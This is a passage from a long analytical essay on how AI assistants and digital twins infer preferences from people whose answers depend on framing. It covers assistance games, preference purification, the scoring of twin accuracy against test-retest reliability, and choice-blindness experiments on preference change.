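Another approach is to infer the preferences of people who choose the same option under every frame. Goldin and Reck (2020) show how to do this in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, and then study what those preferences might indicate about everyone else. They illustrate the method with pension plans, where many workers stay enrolled if their employer signs them up automatically but don't enroll if they have to do it themselves.

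The disease problem, in which 72% of students chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths, is a simple case to try this on. Suppose that the two groups were alike and that talk of saving lives never makes anybody less likely to choose certainty. Then we can divide the students into three groups:

- 22% would choose the certain program under either wording.
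- 28% would choose the gamble under either wording.
- 50% would follow the wording.

Among the consistent half, 22 out of 50, or 44%, prefer the certain program. If everyone in the other half has a preference that the wording hides, the share of all students who prefer certainty could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. To narrow this range, we need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. For example, people who have thought about public health may be both more consistent and more willing to gamble, in which case the consistent students would be a poor guide to the rest.

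The method can help an employer set a default for thousands of workers, but it is less useful to an agent acting for one person whose answers change. Even if most people like Ruth who answered consistently picked plan A, that would be evidence about her only if she already had a preference that resembled theirs. If she has none, the assistant would be acting on other people's preference.

### Assistance games

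In an assistance game, the machine can keep several interpretations of the person open. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed the standard version in 2016, in which a human and a machine share a reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function, revises these probabilities as it observes the human, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

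This gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose the right plan is worth 10 units to Ruth, the wrong one is worth nothing, and her assistant thinks each is equally likely to be right. Enrolling her immediately is worth 5 units on average. If she can answer reliably and answering takes time worth 1 unit to her, asking first is worth 9.

The calculation changes when her answer depends on the question. Suppose the assistant believes that each answer is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others. It asks her to choose three times, and she picks plan A each time:

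P(A is right) = 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%

If the assistant had asked for prices three times instead, it would have become 98% sure that she preferred plan B. A better model would account for the form of the question and predict both sets of answers. But the assistant would then need to know which form reveals her real preference, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, it can't learn that from her behavior.

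If Ruth has no fixed ranking, the assistant can still be uncertain about ordinary facts, such as how often she sees her doctor and whether she expects to need surgery. It can also be uncertain about what she would say if it asked her in a particular way, which is a separate fact for each way of asking. But if she has never settled how much money her doctor is worth to her, there is no hidden number for the assistant to be uncertain about.

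A probability of 50% is also a poor description of someone who has no ranking. Suppose the assistant thinks each plan is equally likely to be the better one, and by the same margin. Adding a dollar a month to plan A should then settle the choice, yet Ruth might be just as undecided as before. Thoma makes a similar point about a renter torn between a small flat near nature and a medium-sized one with a short commute. If she were exactly indifferent, making the second flat slightly larger would lead her to prefer it. More likely, her desires don't determine an answer over a range of sizes.

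A question can reveal Ruth's ranking only if she already has one. If she doesn't, a question can at most help her form one, and the assistant should then care about how she forms it as well as what she answers. The assistant also has less reason to defer to her, since the machine in the standard game defers because the human knows the reward. It might still leave the decision to Ruth because the insurance is hers, but that reason comes from the assistant's role, not from the mathematics of the game.

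Some researchers have relaxed the assumption that the human knows the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes earlier work in which a machine helps someone who is learning the unknown payoffs of several options by trying them. This approach suits a shopper who needs a few nights to find out which pillow she likes, but not someone facing a trade-off that experience doesn't settle.

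### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object to any attempt to reconstruct what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. They call this preference purification, a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In their view, economists who practice it treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distracts the agent and garbles its information. Purification is supposed to recover what the inner agent wanted all along.

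Infante and colleagues test this picture on an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue that institutions should steer people toward choices that leave them better off by their own standards. In a cafeteria, Joe takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Sunstein and Thaler attribute bad decisions to limits on attention, information, intelligence and self-control. So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has none of these limits, and they ask whether he would still take whatever was at the front.

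SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't settle how much pleasure he should give up for how much health. If nothing else he believes or wants settles it either, he makes no error in reasoning by taking the dish that catches his eye. Joe's choices can therefore depend on the display without any mistake, and removing his mistakes need not reveal a ranking. Even if a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and we would have no reason to say that Joe had held it all along.

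Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. For example, when energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who misreads a complicated tariff and pays more has made a mistake. Paying more for the same electricity is worse however she sees the options, but there is no such independent standard for comparing cake with fruit.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and that he would do better by his own standards to take the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding details to the example. In front of the mirror, Joe regrets the cake. But if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would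 have regretted having to eat the fruit. He values his health, but he also values small pleasures and spontaneity. If we ask which Joe represents his true self, the answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

Each side is right about some people. If Joe regrets every cake and never regrets fruit, an agent has good evidence that he would rather it ordered fruit. If he sometimes regrets cake and sometimes regrets fruit, his regrets are just more inconsistent answers. Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in a setting that presents the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that in preference reversals, neither asking people to choose nor asking them for a price looks biased.

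Thoma offers a more plausible version of purification. We need not suppose that the purified preferences are already inside the person. They could be the preferences she ought to have, given what she cares about and the requirements of rationality. Thoma grants that rationality requires a consistent ranking, but argues that this may not be enough to determine which one. Consider a renter comparing three flats:

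| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | Small | Medium | Near |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

She prefers whichever flat is better on more features. This means that D beats C, E beats D, and C beats E, so her preferences run in a circle. She can become consistent by reversing any one of these judgments, but each reversal leads to a different ranking:

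- If D no longer beats C, the ranking is C, E, D.
- If E no longer beats D, the ranking is D, C, E.
- If C no longer beats E, the ranking is E, D, C.

Any of the three flats can come first. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for the inference that she must already have a precise ranking because she ought to have one. An economist or agent who picks a ranking on her behalf has to bring in some other value. Thoma thinks economists often do this without noticing, for example by assuming that people really prefer the healthier snack. This argument doesn't apply to every inconsistency, since some people have settled aims and misjudge how to achieve them. It also doesn't rule out asking the renter to settle the matter herself, but that would create a ranking rather than recover one.

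### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, prefers not to rank the options at all. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without assuming that anyone's preferences are coherent. On this view, a person's interest lies in being able to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on when the time comes. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit at prices Joe is willing to pay serves him well, even if his choice depends on the display.

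Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* argues that this need not make Joe a series of strangers who share a body, because a person can regard her future preferences as her own without knowing what they will be or wishing them to be different. She is leaving later decisions to herself, and the opportunity is hers whether she makes them on impulse or after long thought.

The economist Christian Schubert objects that people sometimes want fewer opportunities. A smoker who is trying to quit might want the shop to refuse to sell him cigarettes next week. Sugden accepts that the criterion may need amending for such cases, but considers them exceptional. He points out that people far more often choose inconsistently without wanting to restrict their own options.

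Sugden designed the criterion for public policy, and it works better for someone who arranges a market than for someone who has to act within it. If Ruth's employer offers plan A at the same price with or without the right to switch at midyear, the assistant should choose the version with that right, however she weighs her doctor against her bills. But she delegated the enrollment so that she would not have to choose, and the deadline is approaching. If neither plan allows her to switch, enrolling her in one closes off the other for a year, and the assistant cannot use the criterion to compare them.

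## How digital twins are scored against people who change their answers

A digital twin doesn't need a true preference ordering, because its makers judge it by whether its answers match the person's. But people change their answers, so a mismatch can mean that the twin was wrong or that the person was inconsistent. Researchers usually allow for this by asking people the same questions twice and comparing the twin's accuracy with how often each person's two answers agree. This is reasonable, but a twin can beat that benchmark while missing half of what the person does, and the benchmark can't detect a reversal like Ruth's.

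To test a twin, researchers typically put the person's data into the language model's prompt and ask a question whose answer they have withheld. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match exactly. On numerical scales, researchers often give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

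Another score is the correlation across people, which is high when the people who give higher answers to a question have twins that also give higher answers. Twins can be equally accurate but differ in correlation. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate how little control they feel over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built only from demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins built from more data might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

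Researchers often divide a digital twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked again later. If she repeats 80% of her answers and the twin matches 72% of them, the twin scores 90%.

### What the main studies found

The most detailed twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The November 2026 revision of the study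 uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives these results for 150 survey questions:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

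Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which sounds nearly perfect. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same method, without any information about the individual. It is more informative to ask how far the twin gets from the most common answer toward the person's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

That is still a substantial gain, and demographics alone provide almost none of it. A smaller open model did better, at 75.2%, after training on other participants' interviews, survey answers and replies to the same questions.

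The interviews and surveys did not help with the economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with both sources missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so they were more predictable than the twins' results suggest. Park and two of his colleagues have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, but they collected the data and did the first analyses before that.

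*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from questionnaires instead of interviews. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personalities, abilities, finances and views. The researchers withheld the answers to 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases, and had the twins predict them. With partial credit, the twins were about 72% accurate, while the people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy when they repeated the tasks. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the people's gives about 88%, but random guessing, which was 59% accurate, gets 72% by the same calculation.

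In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same panel to take part in 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. The studies had 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, with partial credit | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

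Random guessing scored 0.629. Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person improved its accuracy by just over one percentage point compared with a prompt that contained nothing about her. The twins' answers were also closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Park and colleagues asked their twins about politics, religion and family, which people had often discussed in the interviews. They removed survey questions that duplicated an interview question, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about matters that the twins' data often did not cover. When they trained a conventional prediction program on as many as 650 people's answers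 to each new question, the correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. Answers to those 500 questions may contain little information about how someone would respond to an unfamiliar study. The economic games support this explanation, because the interviews did not reveal how people would behave in them and even Park's twins gained nothing from the interviews there.

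The choice of model seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 but also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0% for several more recent models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, none noticeably better than the original twins. Nobody has yet reported testing Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng's questions, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the model from that of the questions.

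The studies also measure correlation differently. Peng and colleagues compute it across people for each question. They note that Park's original study computed it across questions for each person. Correlation across questions can be high even for a twin built with no information about the individual. In the Twin-2K-500 sample, for example, people averaged 4.0 out of 5 on agreeableness and 2.7 on neuroticism. If every twin had this average profile, the twins would still correlate well with most people, because most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. This is probably why twins given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 on Park's personality test. When Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins, the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, while those across questions were medium to large.

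For attitudes close to what a person has already discussed, the best current twins are much better than a demographic stereotype. In a test by Park and colleagues, twins built from demographics matched the answers of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and the person's own answers only 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched that model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Peng's results are the better guide for new kinds of decisions. An assistant that had interviewed Ruth about her life might predict her views on public health care fairly well but her choice of health plan poorly.

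### A ceiling that a twin can beat

Dividing by test-retest agreement assumes that nobody can predict a person better than she predicts herself. This is false. Suppose that when someone asks Daniel whether most people can be trusted, he says yes 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. He gives the same answer on two occasions if he says yes twice or no twice:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

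If a man says yes to a question at random 80% of the time, his answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time. The usual score divides a twin's match rate by that 68%. A twin that always says yes will match him 80% of the time and score 118%. A twin that reproduces his behavior exactly, by saying yes at random 80% of the time, will match him 68% of the time and score 100%. The usual score therefore favors the twin that leaves out his uncertainty over the one that reproduces it.

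The problem is worst for people who lean one way without being firm.

| How often he says yes | Agreement with himself | Accuracy of a twin that always says yes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 115% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 121% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 118% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 110% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same arithmetic shows how uncertain the ceiling is in Park's study. Suppose that every question had two possible answers and that people's answers two weeks apart were independent. If everyone were equally unsteady on every question, agreement of 79.5% would mean that people gave their usual answer about 88% of the time, and a perfect predictor could reach 88%. If people were instead completely steady on some questions and answered the rest at random, a perfect predictor could reach only 79.5%. Real surveys are more complicated,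 but a twin's 72.8% could be close to the limit or well short of it, and we can't tell which from a single retest.

This matters because real twins tend to resemble the twin that always says yes, rather than varying their answers as people do. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), language models answered 15 attitude questions for 14,000 people from a European survey, using each person's background and values. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with that person's own answers. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the same average, so the models' answers were more typical of a profile than those of the people who had it.

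Running the model again did not restore the missing variety. Differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles leave unexplained. Much of that variation is lasting disagreement between people with similar profiles, so the figure doesn't measure how much any one person's answers change. But it does mean that a developer can't learn how often Daniel would say no just by asking his twin many times.

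Typical answers can also score fairly well on average while being inaccurate for the least typical people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had several older models fill in a personality questionnaire for people based on their social media posts. Access to the posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate. The models did better on people with middling scores. For people at the extremes, they often stayed near the middle or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

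A better approach is to have the twin state a probability for each answer. The Brier score then takes the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, so lower is better. If Daniel's twin gives an 80% probability of yes, its average score is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

Suppose a person says yes to a question 80% of the time, and his digital twin is scored by the squared error of the probability it gives for yes, so lower scores are better. The twin's average score is 0.20 if it says 100%, 0.20 if it says 60%, and 0.16 if it says 80%, so it does best by reporting how often he really says yes. Park and colleagues collected such probabilities for 200 of their participants, although their headline results are still based on exact matches.

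### Asking twice in the same words

A steadier person than Daniel can be just as hard to score. Suppose that Ruth picks plan A in 95% of choices but puts the higher price on plan B 95% of the time. If a researcher asks her to choose on two occasions, she will agree with herself

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the time. Her prices will favor the same plan on two occasions equally often. By the usual standard, she has very stable preferences. But if the researcher compares a choice with a pair of prices, they will favor the same plan only

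2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of the time. A retest in the same words can't reveal this.

The main studies repeat their questions in the same form. Toubia and colleagues showed people who repeated a framing experiment the same version as before, which they describe as giving a clean measure of test-retest accuracy. Keeping the version fixed prevents changes in wording from inflating the measured random error. But someone who would reverse her answer under the other wording still counts as fully consistent. The 81.7% agreement in that study therefore mixes settled preferences with preferences that people construct the same way each time.

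This affects which twin looks best. Consider three possible twins for Ruth:

| Twin | Accuracy on choices | Accuracy on prices | Accuracy on an even mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always favors plan A | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Always favors plan B | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Chooses A but prices B higher | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A test that includes only choices can't distinguish the twin that always favors A from the one that reverses as Ruth does. Both would score 105% of her test-retest agreement. A company that saw this result might conclude that the consistent twin had captured what Ruth wants, even though it matches her answers to only one kind of question.

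### Which effects twins reproduce

Researchers have checked whether twins respond to wording and context as people do, and the results are erratic.

| Experiment | People | Twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing outcomes as gains or losses | More willing to take risks with losses | Same effect in GPT-4.1-mini twins, none in DeepSeek twins |
| Suggesting a high or low number before asking how many African countries are in the UN | Answers move toward the number | No effect; 98.8% give the correct answer, 54 |
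| Offering a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk | About 45% refuse | 4% refuse |
| Making green energy the default | More people choose it | No clear effect |
| Making organ donation the default | No effect | Strong effect |

These results come from Toubia and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Zhang and Ma. The GPT and DeepSeek twins used data from the same people but differed in their results, so a twin's susceptibility to framing can depend on which company's model it runs on. Zhang and Ma found that newer models reproduced from 5 to 11 of 16 effects.

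Another problem is that a twin can apparently reproduce a bias because the model's training data included research on it, even if the twin has learned nothing about the person. For the organ donation question, Peng and colleagues used the wording of a famous 2003 experiment, which was probably in the training data. The twins showed the published effect, but the people in the new study did not. They had slightly altered the green energy question, and on that one the people showed an effect and the twins did not.

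Peng and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested two effects of adding an option to a choice. In the attraction effect, the new option is clearly worse than one existing option but not the other. Nobody should want it, but adding it makes the option that beats it more popular. In the compromise effect, the new option makes an existing one more popular by making it look like a moderate choice. The researchers tested 501 people and their twins with newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans that differed in price and quality.

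The people showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the compromise effect overall, although people who took longer to decide did, and the twins shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Besides failing to reproduce context effects, the twins had trouble predicting which phone plan or printer a person would pick. They correctly predicted 58% of choices between two options, where guessing would have been right half the time.

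When twins do respond to an experiment, they often respond too strongly. In Park's five experiments, the effect was typically 4.9 times as large among twins built from interviews and surveys as among people, and 8.2 times as large among demographic twins. Researchers measured these effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within the groups, so twins that move by the right amount but vary half as much as people show an effect twice as large. Part of the improvement from richer data came from more realistic variation. The twins were much better at ranking the experiments by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92 between their effect sizes and people's, but five experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

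Richer data did not make digital twins less hyper-rational, Peng and colleagues' term for being better informed and more calculating than people. In Park's economic games, twins' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money, and adding interviews and surveys did not narrow the gap. Training a model on other participants' data did not help either, because the twins then contributed too much to others instead of too little.

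Digital twins can match people's average response without predicting how each person will answer. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. The framing effect was similar in size for people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94). But within each wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twin's answer was no useful guide to the person's. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

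Some of these experiments have little to do with anything in a person's profile, so Wang and colleagues also tried a more favorable case, asking models to predict how Democrats and Republicans judged each other and how they thought the other party felt about them. The newer GPT-5.4 was only slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini at telling individuals apart, with an average correlation of 0.22 compared with 0.19, but its average error in estimating the gaps between the parties was about half as large.

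### Whether a twin should reproduce framing effects

Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should be "improved" humans or should also reproduce people's departures from rational behavior and gaps in their knowledge. Twins used for prediction should reproduce both, because when people are inconsistent in regular ways, making a twin more consistent makes its predictions worse. A hospital that wants to know how patients will react to a leaflet needs twins that react to its wording as patients do. Twins that know every fact and ignore framing won't help the hospital choose which version to print.

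It is less clear what makes a twin a good delegate for someone who wants it to decide for her. Peng and colleagues suggest that treating twins as well-informed advisors may be more promising than treating them as copies. A twin's failure to imitate her could sometimes be an advantage. Someone who doesn't know how many countries are in Africa would hardly want her assistant to share her ignorance, or to offer more for a keyboard because it had just seen a large number. A twin that chose and priced consistently would also be harder to exploit with a money pump.

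But a twin's consistency may come from the model instead of the person. In one of the experiments in Twin-2K-500, every twin chose the safer of two gambles in every version of the problem. People were divided, and their choices changed with the version. The twins were consistent, but they followed a cautious policy that many of the people did not share. As with the renter and her three flats, a person can become consistent in several ways, so a twin's consistency doesn't show that it resolves the conflict as that person would.

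Some apparent mistakes may also express what a person values. Keeping all the money in a sharing game maximizes earnings, but a woman who gives half of it away may be doing so deliberately. If so, a twin that keeps more for her misrepresents her values without correcting any error. Refusing the vaccine is harder to defend, since it doubles the risk of death, but some people may think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Nearly all the twins accept the vaccine, but that doesn't show whether those people are confused.

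Peng and colleagues also found differences between twins and people that were unrelated to consistency. The twins' answers showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. A twin used as an advisor could therefore be perfectly coherent and still give a person advice that fits the model's answers better than her own views. Accuracy and coherence don't show that a more coherent twin has removed mistakes the person would want removed, and its makers would need evidence of that before using it as a delegate.

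### Twins that change their own answers

Twins' answers also depend on how a question is asked, though often on details that would not affect a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, describes this as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, the requirement that equivalent versions of a test give the same result. It cites work in which trivial changes, such as relabeling the options, could lead models to change their answers more than 70% of the time. Models also produce different personality profiles depending on whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers and on which end of the scale comes first.

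Average accuracy can hide this instability. Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen ways of building their twins, varying the model, the format of the personal data, and the instructions, and accuracy stayed between about 68% and 72%. But two twins that are each right on 72% of the same yes-or-no questions may make different mistakes. If their errors never overlap, they will predict opposite answers for the same person on 56% of the questions. A developer who compares only their scores could regard them as interchangeable.

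*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compares 60 versions of each twin, which combine three models, five amounts of personal information, two ways of presenting it, and prompts with or without explicit reasoning. The participants and test questions stay the same, so differences in the results come from how the twin was built. The same approach could show how often the 60 twins of one person disagree with one another, which would be useful to know before relying on any one of them.

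This instability also makes it harder to test whether twins construct preferences as people do. Suppose Ruth's twin picks plan A in one format and plan B in another. The switch might reflect that Ruth cares about money and gives it more weight when pricing, or it might come from a tendency to pick the option labeled "1". To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the labels and layout separately from the form of the question, and check that the twin's choice changes only when Ruth's does.

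### A better test

Researchers would learn more by asking each person the same questions in at least two equivalent forms and repeating each form several times. They could then estimate how often the person gives each answer in each form and compare those frequencies with the probabilities the person's twin assigns. For Ruth, a good twin would give plan A a 95% chance of being chosen and a 5% chance of being priced higher, and would get a good Brier score in both forms. A twin that gave plan A a 95% chance in both forms would score equally well on choices but very badly on prices.

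Researchers should also check whether each twin's answer shifts with its person's when the form of a question changes. Suppose that half of 100 people follow a question's wording and the other half give the same answer regardless. If half of the twins also follow the wording, in the same direction, the average framing effect will be exactly right. But if those twins belong to a random half of the people, only about 50 of the 100 twins will match their person's response to the change, no better than chance. To detect this, researchers need each person's answers to both versions. Wang's correlations come close, but each person in those experiments saw only one wording, so the correlations show whether a twin can predict who gives a higher answer than others under that wording, not who would change their answer.

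The repetitions matter because a person can change her answer by chance. Daniel, who says yes 80% of the time whatever the wording, will give different answers to two versions of the question 32% of the time. A researcher with one answer to each version might think the wording had influenced him. With ten answers to each, the researcher could usually tell his wavering from Ruth's reversal.

Such tests are demanding but feasible. Loomes and Pogrebna got more than 70 choices from each participant in a single study of gambles. The main difficulty is that people remember their answers and may try to be consistent, which would make the effect of the form look smaller than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by spreading the questions over several days and mixing them with others, but people will probably still notice if they are asked about their own health plan ten times.

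Researchers should also report the results separately for each form. A combined score, like the scores a reward model learns from pooled labels, depends on how many questions of each form they chose to include.

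## How asking can change what a person wants

So far in Ruth's case, the procedure has shaped only her answers, and she would presumably give the same ones tomorrow. But being asked a question can also change what a person wants. Researchers who ask someone the same question many times assume that asking doesn't change her preferences.

We can tell these effects apart by asking the original question again. If Ruth fills in the pricing form and then picks plan A again, the form affected only her prices. If she picks plan B, and still picks it next week, the form has changed what she wants. An agent can check for a frame's effect by asking in another way. But if what the person wants has changed, all her later answers may change, however the agent asks.

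### Defending a choice one did not make

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers secretly misinform people about their own answers. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and at most 26% if we count those who later said something had seemed wrong. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but it made no difference whether the two women looked alike.

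Some participants who were handed the photograph of the woman they had rejected justified choosing her with features that only she had. Others described the woman they had picked. One praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped choices. This effect is called choice blindness, and Wu also found it in annotators of chatbot replies.

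People may not care much about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements. One was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a glued slip of paper had come away and reversed two statements. "Forbidden" now read "permitted", next to the same rating. Participants caught 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They caught more when their rating was extreme, but still missed 31% of the reversals when it was at the very end of the scale.

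Accepting a false record doesn't prove that someone has changed her mind. She might accept it out of inattention and still hold her original opinion, so researchers have to ask her again to find out.

### What remains a week later

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the experiment with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again in the same session. Participants chose the same face again in 93% of the ordinary pairs but in only 57% of all swapped pairs. When they had not noticed the swap, they did so only 44% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had originally rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also found that people's preferences moved toward the swapped face within seconds, but the change had gone a week later.

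Political opinions seem to shift for longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran the same experiment on 140 people and then on another 232, mostly Swedish students. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policies on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, after the software had moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the other half also had to explain it. They accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They rated the policies again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. For the answers they had accepted, the combined results show these average shifts toward the false answer:

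| | Minutes later | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read out the false answer | 20 points | 10 points |
| Also explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

After a week, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original. Among answers that the software had not altered, 12% and 17% had switched sides.

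These numbers probably overstate the effect. The software picked at random which answers to alter, but participants decided which alterations to accept, and they tended to accept them on policies they were less sure about. Their opinions on those policies might have drifted more anyway. It is safer to compare all the altered answers, including the ones people corrected, with all the unaltered ones. After a week, the altered answers had moved 4.6 points further in the first experiment and 7.3 points further in the second. If people who corrected a false answer were unaffected by it, the whole effect must come from the half who accepted it:

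First experiment: 4.6 / 0.516 ≈ 9 points

Second experiment: 7.3 / 0.496 ≈ 15 points

This is still a substantial change from one brief conversation, after a week of ordinary life.

The evidence that explaining a false answer strengthens its effect is weaker. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones (56% against 46% in the second experiment), so those who still accepted a false answer may have been unusually unsure. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift measured a few minutes later, which could be chance. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted did not shift further.

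Secretly changing several of people's survey answers can affect how they intend to vote. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed 160 people on 12 issues that divided the two main coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 of them, the experimenter replaced the completed form with one that favored the other side. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition they favored. The participants' voting intention moved an average of 15.9 points out of 100 toward the altered result, compared with 1.7 points toward the real result in the control group.

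The 48% whom Hall and colleagues count as willing to consider changing sides include the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched coalitions, while another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The experimenters explained the trick immediately afterward, so we don't know whether any of these changes would have lasted until the election. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers even when they didn't notice the alteration, so some of the original opinion may have survived.

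One explanation for the lasting shifts is that people misremember what they said. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), for 68% of the altered answers they had accepted, participants later remembered their original answer as closer to the false version. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they believe they have said before, much as they infer other people's attitudes from their behavior. They don't consider this irrational, since people have good reason to believe their own survey forms, and the inference goes wrong only because somebody has tampered with the form.

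On this account, a person constructs her next answer partly from a false record. Her values and her knowledge of the issue may be unchanged, but she now also remembers taking a side. That memory is enough to mislead an agent that treats her later answer as independent confirmation of the record.

### Liking what one has chosen

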